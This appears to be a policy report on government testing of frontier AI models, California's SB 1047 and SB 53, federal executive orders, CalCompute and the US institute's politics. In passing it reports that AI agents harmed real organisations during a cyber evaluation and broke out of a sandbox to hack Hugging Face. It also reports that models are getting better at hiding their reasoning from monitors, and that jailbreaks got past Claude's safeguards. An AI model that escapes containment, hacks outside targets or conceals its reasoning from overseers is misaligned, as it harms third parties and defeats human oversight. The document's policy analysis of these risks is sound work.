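More capable models have made the 2024 tests obsolete. On Epoch AI's *o1* page, which compares models across many benchmarks, o1 ranked first of 86 when it came out and now ranks 124th of 248. The hardest challenge that any model solved in the Institute's 2024 tests had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes. The network attack in the Kimi K3 test would take an expert about 20 hours, and the two most capable models had already completed it, one in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. Evaluators will soon need harder tests. Specialists take longer to build each new test of this kind, and longer to check it when a model fails for an unexpected reason.

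Multiple-choice questions and simulated networks also leave out the person using the model. Both of the 2024 reports recommended studies of how much a model helps people carry out real tasks, which researchers call uplift. For biology, that means finding volunteers, giving some of them a model, and watching how well they work in a laboratory. This is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and it requires experience with human experiments. The science is still unsettled two years later. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, with a deadline of February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that NIST now uses in the Institute's name.)

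Testing can cause harm. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during what it called a "routine cyber evaluation". MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the institute changed its testing procedures afterwards. The UK institute was probably the world's most experienced government tester. A new state laboratory would have faced the same danger with less experience containing it, and might have had to answer to the people its tests had harmed.

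Evaluators are also losing one of their best sources of evidence, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they act. They read it to learn why a model failed or whether it was trying to get round a rule. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK institute reported in December that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

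This affects people who review documents as well as those who run tests. A developer may report that its staff read a model's reasoning and found no sign of harmful intentions. A reviewer could have given that considerable weight in 2024, but in 2026 would have to ask how much of the model's thinking appeared in the text. Few people outside the leading developers and testing institutes know how to find out.

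## Access to unreleased models

On August 29, 2024, the day the California Senate gave SB 1047 its final vote, the Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let it test their new models. SC Magazine reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the arrangement on X, writing, "We think it's important that this happens at the national level." Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) linked the agreements to the California bill as part of a wider push to limit catastrophic risks.

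The Institute would get access to the models for as long as the companies agreed to provide it. The Division, which legislators had cut from the bill two weeks earlier, would have received only documents, which developers would have been required to submit.

### The August 2024 agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent, with the US AI Safety Institute. The memoranda were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). Under them, the Institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that the Institute and the companies would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and that the Institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with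 its British counterpart.

Access after release is useful because people find new jailbreaks once a model is public, and developers keep changing their models. But NIST did not announce which models counted as major, how long before release the Institute would get them, or how long it could keep testing. Nor did NIST announce that companies had to follow the Institute's suggestions or delay a release until the Institute finished its work.

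In its first two tests, the Institute had only a limited period with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI gave it a version of o1 without some of the planned protections. Staff could query both models. NIST did not say in its announcement that the Institute would get the models' weights, and neither published report describes a test that needed them.

The agreements still went further than the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had made to the White House. FedScoop reported that those commitments did not let the government examine a model in the way the new agreements did. By late August, only two of the sixteen companies had signed such agreements with the Institute.

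### What the Division would have received

Under the June 2024 text, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have had to send the Division a copy of its safety and security protocol before training began. The developer would then have had ten business days to send any changes. After releasing the model, the developer would have had up to 30 days to submit its first certification of compliance, including the outcome of its own risk assessment.

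Suppose a developer finished training a model on March 1, tested it during March and released it on April 1. The Division might not have seen the test results until May 1, a month after release. The Institute's agreements were meant to give it access to the model during March.

The main exception was safety incidents. A developer had to report one within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. This duty did not depend on a release, so the Division could have learned during March that someone had stolen the model's weights.

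The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the certification under penalty of perjury, describe the materials they had read, and give contact details for any outsiders whose work they had relied on. The Division could then have asked an outside evaluator cited by the developer what the developer had left out. But the bill did not require the evaluator to answer, and a confidentiality agreement might have prevented it from doing so.

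The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The Attorney General could ask for unredacted protocols and audit reports, but the bill gave no similar right to the test records. Auditors could see whatever unredacted material they needed. The state might therefore have had to rely on an auditor's description of the tests, or seek the records through an investigation or a lawsuit.

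None of these provisions would have let a state employee run a model. The state would have had two ways to learn about models without relying on developers' reports. One was the customer records, including payment details and IP addresses, that operators of large computing clusters would have had to keep for seven years. These records could have revealed a training run that a developer had not mentioned. The requirement applied to operators with customers, so it probably would not have covered a developer that trained models on its own machines.

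Employees were the other source of information about unreleased models. The final bill protected employees and contractors who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the company had broken no law. An engineer could have told the state about an unreleased model months before any certification was due. But the report would have gone to lawyers, who would have needed someone else to judge whether the engineer was right.

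### What readers and testers can find out

A reader with documents from several developers can compare them and see, for example, that four test whether their models help users obtain dangerous pathogens and a fifth does not. A reader can also check whether a developer did what it promised. SB 1047 would have required each protocol to describe when the developer would shut a model down. If an incident report described those conditions and the developer had kept the model running, the Division could have told the Attorney General, without testing the model, that the developer had broken its protocol.

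But readers of a developer's report depend on what the developer knows and chooses to write down. When the UK institute attacked Claude's safeguards with private jailbreaks in 2024, it routinely got round them. A developer that had tried only public jailbreaks and found defences against them could have honestly reported that its safeguards worked. A careful reader might have asked for harder tests, but could not have learned the results unless someone ran them.

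Testers also cannot learn from querying a model whether an intruder has copied its weights or whether staff followed their own safety protocol, and they learn little about how the company uses the model internally. A developer might use a new model to write code and run experiments for months before sending it to a government tester, and only an incident report would reveal an accident during that time.

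The Institute was therefore much better able to find out whether a model was dangerous. The Division's advantage would have been in checking whether developers were following their safety protocols, at least until legislators changed the bill to require redacted copies of the protocols instead of full ones.

### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. A detailed protocol may reveal how a company builds its models, and readers may learn something dangerous from a published biological test. The final version of SB 1047 would have let developers redact protocols and audit reports where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or information that other laws made confidential.

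The state would also have had to protect the unredacted copies it received. Anyone can request a state agency's records under the California Public Records Act, so a company could have asked for a competitor's protocol. The bill exempted protocols and audit reports from such requests. The Legislative Counsel's summary lists no such exemption for compliance statements or incident reports, though other exceptions in public records law might have protected parts of them.

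These rules would probably have been enough to protect trade secrets, which state regulators already handle in other industries. Information about weapons would have been harder to protect, because the Division would have had to publish a summary of its findings each year and its staff would have had to decide which details were safe to include. A sentence about a model's help with one laboratory step may look harmless to someone who does not know that most attempts fail at that step. Federal specialists who know this may be unable to explain it to someone without a security clearance.

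Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be classified from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. A state tester who got a model to produce a workable design might not have been able to lawfully keep the result or publish it. An office that only read documents would have faced this problem less often, but a developer could not have sent it classified test results.

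In 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA) helped the Institute, which still published detailed reports on its unclassified tests. The current federal arrangement is much more secretive.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

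Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", early users that the developer and the government choose together. The partners are meant to help protect critical infrastructure before the model is released more widely. The order requires protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. It also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models, so a developer can decline to take part.

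This threshold depends on what a model can do, which avoids the main weakness of California's count of computing operations. But the benchmark is classified, so under the order a developer has to ask the government whether its model meets the threshold. A developer could have worked out for itself whether SB 1047 applied. The order's threshold also covers hacking alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would fall below it, although the developer could still offer the model to the Institute. Biden's 2024 memorandum had asked the Institute to test for both dangers.

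The White House first considered a 90-day review. It postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Thirty days is enough for some useful work. The Institute assessed GLM-5.2 and published the results 22 days after the model came out. At the same speed, it would have eight days left to discuss the results with a developer. But 30 days is the maximum, and laboratory studies with volunteers would be hard to complete in that time.

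The order does not mention the Institute by name. It gives the main jobs to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and requires them to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. Leading American companies had agreed in May to submit models for federal testing before release, but how that arrangement fits with the order is unclear because the government has kept the details secret.

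The administration said in August that it had finished the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the undisclosed testing arrangements. The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026).

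Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had already previewed the framework to a selected group of companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for it to be published. They argued that the secrecy helped the largest companies, since everyone else had to plan without knowing the rules. Open-source developers have a particular reason to want to know the rules in advance, because they cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

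The NSA's role has also drawn criticism. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside is there to catch mistakes. There are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposes that NIST publish such criteria and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not take money from the developers they would assess.

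This would probably help catch technical errors. It would do less to make the process independent, because the centres Liu names work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which also oversees the NSA. They might hesitate to challenge a decision the department wanted.

The order gives states no part in the testing. A section on cyber defence directs federal officials to help state and local authorities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". California might therefore be able to use such a model to protect its own networks before the public could use it, without learning how the model had scored on the government's tests.

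### Incident reports under SB 53

California's current law, SB 53, gives the public more information than SB 1047 would have, and sooner. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact these documents, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

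The law also gives the state some information about unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes this duty, which suggests that the office's cybersecurity staff handle the summaries. The summaries are confidential, and only employees who need to know their contents can read them. They could give the state early warning of a risk, but only if the developer has looked for it and someone at the office can understand the findings.

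SB 53 is much weaker on incidents than the final version of SB 1047. The table compares the two bills' duties, with SB 53's as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Report if this demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Report if this leads to death or injury |
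| A model acts outside its developer's control | Report if this demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Report if this leads to death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls | No separate category | Report if this materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Immediate danger to life | 72 hours | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
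| Who receives the report | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |

Legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that had caused harm, one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The effect became clear in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and Wiener said Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

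SB 1047 would have been more likely to require a report, since an incident did not have to injure anyone to be reportable. But OpenAI could have argued that an attack on one company did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The model would also have had to be large and expensive enough to be covered. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold.

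The public cannot yet tell how many reports the state has received, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin publishing yearly summaries until January 2027. Those summaries will combine the incidents and omit the developers' names. CalMatters (2025) wrote that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility".

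The state also has few ways to check what it receives. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the Attorney General to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. SB 53's whistleblower protections are also narrower than those in SB 1047, because they cover only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents and exclude contractors.

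*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by Ziosi and twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws while relying on companies' expertise for now. But it too calls for California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the state has begun to hire people who know the field.

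Newsom has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed McNerney's bill on independent verification organisations and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. In November, GovOps, which would have housed the Division, recommended much stronger rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, a state power to order emergency shutdowns, and compulsory independent testing during training, development and use.

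Testing during training would start much earlier than the 30 days the federal order offers, and developers could not refuse it. Independent organisations would do the testing, so the state would still have to decide how much of their evidence its own staff could see. The state would also need new legislation to make the testing compulsory.

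## CalCompute as a possible testing facility

CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047, might have given California a place to test frontier models. But the bill required only a plan for the cluster, and most tests need far less computing power than training does.

### What SB 1047 provided

In the spring versions of the bill, the Department of Technology would have hired consultants to plan CalCompute. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, the consultants' first objective was to study the safe and secure deployment of large AI models. They would also have determined which projects the cluster should support and what computing California already had for responding to an emergency. They would have assessed, too, whether CalCompute could help keep technology specialists in public service, which might have eased the Division's hiring problem.

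The final text from the California Legislature replaced the consultants with a 14-member consortium inside GovOps. The Secretary of Government Operations would choose eight members, and legislative leaders would choose the other six. Members would come from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations, public interest groups and state agencies, and would include independent technical experts. The consortium's plan had to support research that benefits the public and widen access to computing, but the text no longer included the specific objective of studying safe deployment.

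The final bill set no size, budget or opening date for the cluster. It required GovOps to send the consortium's plan to the Legislature by January 1, 2026, but only if the Legislature first provided money. If Newsom had signed the bill, the state would at best have had a plan by early 2026 and would still have had to decide whether to build the cluster. The Department of Technology's estimate of $7.4 million a year was therefore for a cluster of undecided size.

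Neither version of the bill linked CalCompute to the state's oversight of developers. In the April version, the Division and CalCompute both belonged to the Department of Technology, but CalCompute was not among the Division's listed duties. The final bill gave the Board of Frontier Models no role in CalCompute and reserved no computing time for testing covered models. The consortium could have recommended giving evaluators some computing time, since it had to propose a way of choosing users.

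The bill would have required CalCompute to employ people to train its users, which might have helped California produce more testers. The bill also gave preference to placing the cluster within the University of California, which could have accepted private donations for it. That provision didn't bar AI developers from donating, and testing a developer's models on a cluster it had paid for would have created a conflict of interest.

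### How much computing a test needs

SB 1047 did not require CalCompute to be as large as the clusters the bill regulated, but their minimum speed of 10^20 operations per second is a useful comparison. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days.

A test is much smaller. Ten attempts at the simulated network attack that government testers gave Kimi K3 could use a billion tokens. Suppose that the model has 100 billion *active parameters*, meaning the ones it uses to process each token. (Many large models leave most of their parameters idle at any given step.) Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token:

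- 2 operations × 10^11 active parameters = 2 × 10^11 operations per token
- 2 × 10^11 operations × 10^9 tokens = 2 × 10^20 operations
- 2 × 10^20 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 2 seconds

A real test would take longer, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when a model generates text. The calculation also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows as the text gets longer. But even at 1% of its maximum speed, the cluster would need only 200 seconds.

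The model's writing speed would cause a much longer delay, because it writes tokens one after another. At 100 tokens per second, a model would take 12 days to write the 100 million tokens allowed in one attempt, and adding chips to run other attempts would not shorten that one. In practice, agents usually read far more tokens than they write, and reading is much faster, so an attempt should finish sooner.

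The cost is also modest. A 10^26-operation training run costs $100 million at $1 per 10^18 operations, and at that price the billion-token test would cost $200. Running a model uses chips less efficiently than training one, but even at a hundred times that price the test would cost $20,000. By comparison, California expected to pay more than $200,000 for a single position under SB 53.

The Division mainly lacked testing staff and access to developers' models. A computing cluster would have provided neither, and a developer that agreed to a test could have run the model on its own machines.

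CalCompute would have been more useful for open-weight models, which the state could have tested without anyone's permission. But the state would not have needed a large cluster for this either. Stored at one byte each, the 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, take up 405 gigabytes. That fits in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the state could have rented.

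### Tests that need more

Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to test whether an attacker could remove its safeguards or give it new abilities. SB 1047 required developers to explain how their own tests accounted for such changes. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model, so fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would take 6 × 10^20 operations, or six seconds at the cluster's full speed. Evaluators would find it harder to get the developer's permission than to get enough computing power.

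To update the bill's fine-tuning threshold, which started at 3 × 10^25 operations, GovOps would ideally have known what that much fine-tuning can do to a model. An experiment to find out would take three and a half days on a cluster running 10^20 operations per second. A single experiment large enough to meet the bill's $10 million minimum would also have cost more than Congress gave the Institute in 2024. GovOps would have had to rely on what developers and researchers had already found.

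Long agent tests also become expensive when evaluators run many of them. Testing one model on a hundred tasks like the network attack, with ten attempts each, could use 100 billion tokens. That comes to 2 × 10^22 operations, which would cost $20,000 at the lower price and $2 million, a fifth of the Institute's yearly funding, at the higher one. Each attempt also needs its own simulated network of about 20 machines, though ordinary computers can run those.

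The best reason for an evaluator to own a cluster is to keep a developer's weights safe. SB 1047 required developers to guard their models against "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services). A university cluster open to startups and outside researchers would be a poor place to store an unreleased model. The bill required CalCompute to own and host its platform, so the state could have built a separate, locked-down section, but the bill did not ask the consortium to plan one. A developer would have had good reason to offer remote access instead, and the state would then have had little need for the cluster.

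### Federal computing in 2024

The Institute did not need a supercomputer for its two joint tests in 2024, because its staff queried Claude and o1 without having the models' weights. But the federal government had much more computing power than California could have offered the Division.

One source was the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. *What Is CalCompute?* describes the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the state cluster, as a group of University of California students, alumni and faculty. In *Where Things Stand*, the coalition puts the pilot's capacity at about 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, equal to about 5,000 H100 chips, and calls this insufficient for the country's research needs. At the same rate per chip, a cluster at SB 1047's threshold would need more than 130,000 H100s.

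The table shows how long each job would take at full theoretical speed. The pilot's times are also optimistic because no single job could use all of its capacity, which is spread over several systems.

| Job | Operations | Cluster at SB 1047's threshold | NAIRR pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test using one billion tokens | 2 × 10^20 | 2 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Fine-tuning on one billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 | 6 seconds | 2.7 minutes |
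| 100 long agent tasks, ten attempts each | 2 × 10^22 | 3.3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Fine-tuning at SB 1047's threshold | 3 × 10^25 | 3.5 days | 92 days |
| Training at SB 1047's threshold | 10^26 | 12 days | 307 days |

The pilot could therefore have handled ordinary tests easily, but it was too small to study very large fine-tuning runs in a reasonable time.

The Department of Energy also offers researchers time on its supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, through a programme called INCITE. Researchers normally get time by submitting proposals, which works for a long study but not for a test in the few weeks before a model's release. The Institute could ask for help through its national security task force, which included the department, but it is unclear how much of the department's computing the Institute has used.

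Researchers at California's universities could apply to the same programmes, which reduced the Institute's advantage in ordinary computing. But the state had no equivalent of the classified computers at the nuclear weapons laboratories, which federal specialists can use to test what information a model can provide about weapon design.

### CalCompute since the veto

Wiener brought CalCompute back in SB 53. In a statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he said the cluster would be used for research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models. The committee described CalCompute's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing". But according to the committee's summary, the bill kept the two broad aims of SB 1047, public-interest research and wider access, and did not require testing.

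SB 53 also changed the consortium's membership, giving four seats to universities and national laboratories, four to technology and AI experts, three to labour organisations and three to public interest groups. SB 1047 had allowed staff from state agencies to join, but SB 53 has no seats for them, so the Office of Emergency Services could not ask for a testing facility as a member. An experienced evaluator could still fill one of the expert seats.

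GovOps estimated that planning would cost $2.5 million, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The money would pay for expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project and write the report, but not for a cluster. GovOps could not break the figure down, and it expected to rely on contract workers because the bill allowed so little time. The committee said the cost to the University of California of running a cluster, if it ran one, was unknown but potentially significant. New York's Empire AI, which the coalition considers the closest American equivalent, is a $400 million project.

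Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The following month, Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) reported that the state had launched CalCompute to look into a cluster for startups and nonprofit researchers. The law required GovOps to submit the consortium's report on costs, possible funding and rules for use by January 1, 2027. But as with SB 1047, nothing could start until the Legislature provided money.

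In the spring of 2026, the coalition still listed the appropriation as pending, and another of its pages, *What the Consortium Does*, said that nobody had been appointed. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on April 23, included a request from the Department of Technology for its own work under SB 53. It also listed several GovOps requests, on education and civil rights, but none for CalCompute. This was only one hearing, and it is unclear whether the budget the Legislature passed in June included the planning money.

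Volunteers have tried to write the report that SB 53 calls for. Their nonprofit, which shares the coalition's website and is also called CalCompute, appealed for about $13,700, less than 1% of GovOps's estimate. It planned to spend $10,000 of this on renting computers, partly to benchmark language models and test how well open-weight models resist misuse. Its report could help legislators but would not satisfy the law, which requires one from the state's own consortium. As of early December 2026, the deadline is less than four weeks away, so a consortium appointed now would have almost no time to write its report.

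California's public colleges have meanwhile been adding computing capacity without CalCompute. CENIC AIR, a shared network that the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) helps to run, had 1,044 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) at more than 20 campuses by March 2026, according to SDSC (2026). The colleges own the machines, and specialists run the system centrally. *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reported in November that some colleges are also setting up their own data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT. It also reported that the University of California and the community colleges are discussing expanding these efforts.

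These machines are for teaching and research, and a large model needs many chips close together, so an evaluator could not simply combine GPUs from 20 campuses. But one well-equipped campus could run many tests of open-weight models. To start testing these models in 2027, California could ask a university for computing time and spend its initial funding on staff.

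## Independence and survival through political change

Congress has never passed a law creating the Institute. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order, so a later president could close it, rename it or change its work without a vote in Congress. The Institute has kept testing models since the order ended, but three directors have left, its name has changed twice, and in 2026 it stopped publishing test results.

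### The change of president

In December 2024 the Institute had supporters in both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported that groups representing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft wanted Congress to make it permanent. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-led the Senate's AI caucus, thought NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to give technical help to the whole government. But Senator Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Senate commerce committee, had vocally criticized Biden's order. Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University, wrote that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or an attempt at censorship. He still expected a Republican administration to have more political room for focused work on the biggest risks.

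President Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week in office. He also ordered a 180-day review of everything agencies had done under it, which Brookings thought could still end with the Institute becoming permanent. Elizabeth Kelly, the Institute's first director, left in February 2025. That month the press reported plans to dismiss about 500 recent hires across NIST. The agency dismissed far fewer, but young bodies like the Institute, then barely a year old, are especially vulnerable to such cuts because federal employees have the least protection in their first year or two. Establishing the Institute by statute would not have protected its new staff, because the same rules apply at permanent agencies.

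In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

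Britain had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name earlier that year. The UK institute began without a statute too, but it kept testing, with about eight times the American institute's budget. Steady funding and political support can serve much of the purpose of a statute.

The US Institute was renamed a second time after an executive order in September 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump told every department to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and that some agencies were still using the old term in December. People drafting bills about the Institute in Congress still tend to use its previous name.

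The technical work of the US AI Safety Institute's staff held up better than this would suggest, and they became faster and more careful testers without a statute. But without one, the administration was free to decide which models they tested and what the public heard about the results.

### Directors and the White House in 2026

In April 2026 the Institute hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as its director. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced Burns out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about Burns's time at Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration.

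It was legitimate to worry that a director who had just left Anthropic would be testing its models and those of its rivals. But people who know how to test frontier models have often worked for one of the few companies that build them, as Paul Christiano had. Ruling out a company's former employees because of a political quarrel with that company shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

About a week after the Post's report, the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall. According to MeriTalk, Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. He resigned in July, after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason and made NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, acting head. According to ExecutiveGov, a department official indicated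 to the press that Fall's appointment had always been interim. The department said it would announce a new director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

By then the test reports had also stopped. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 had come out as recently as July. NIST has since published its draft guide to measuring uplift, so the public can still learn something about the Institute's methods.

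Reports of who now directs the staff come from unnamed sources. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the Institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the Institute six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns left. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

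The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials said the Institute's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the Institute, pointing instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. Because they come from different people, some closer tie to the White House is likely, but the government has confirmed on the record only Fall's resignation and Raman's temporary appointment.

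Critics of the move to the White House fear that politics will shape the Institute's conclusions, or that officials will alter or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The Institute had published nothing like its 2024 reports on Claude and o1 for any later American model, which gives this worry some support, but the gap began long before anyone reported the move.

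Others think that the Institute could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by working closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the Institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Those decisions now affect model releases. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. In 2024 a developer could ignore the Institute's advice, but if the White House can hold back a release, it could do so because of a bad test result.

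Outsiders cannot tell whether this happens, since officials might delay a model because of a test, a dispute with its developer, or a lack of time to review it. On August 4, five Democratic senators complained to the administration about "unpredictable oversight" and "opaque standards" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The extra money has not arrived. The Institute may well have gained influence over decisions but lost the freedom to disagree with them in public.

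The loss matters more because the administration relies heavily on companies' voluntary promises. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. An Institute that published its findings could have helped the public judge whether companies were keeping those promises.

### Would a state office have been safer?

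If SB 1047 had become law with the Division still in it, closing the office would have required another law, not just a governor's order. The bill also required the Division to publish a summary of its findings every year, so an official who wanted to stop the summaries would have had to break the law or change it. The Institute had no such protection when its reports stopped.

A governor could still have weakened the office. The governor would have appointed most of the Board and its executive officer, and the GovOps secretary serves the governor. A hostile governor could have stalled the Board without firing anyone, by leaving seats empty. California has already had the same problem with CalCompute, whose planning consortium still had no members in the spring of 2026, according to campaigners.

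Money would have been another weak point, because the Division could not have spent even the developers' fees until the Legislature appropriated them. Newsom, who doubted that the state was ready for this kind of regulation, would have made its first appointments. His term ends in January 2027, so a new governor would have taken office in the same year that the Division gained the power to change the computing threshold.

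The state plan had one safeguard that the federal government lacks. California's governor cannot dismiss the state Attorney General, who is elected separately, whereas the president can dismiss the US Attorney General at will. If a governor had silenced the Division, the state Attorney General would have lost its technical advice but could still have hired consultants and sued a developer.

New York has enacted the closest equivalent to the Division. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed New York's RAISE Act, SB 53 and a Michigan bill as the three most significant recent state bills on frontier AI, all of which would have required major developers to publish safety and security protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to add an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and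 insurers. Large developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, the same deadline as SB 1047, and the office will publish annual reports. These duties begin on January 1, 2027, so the office has no enforcement record yet.

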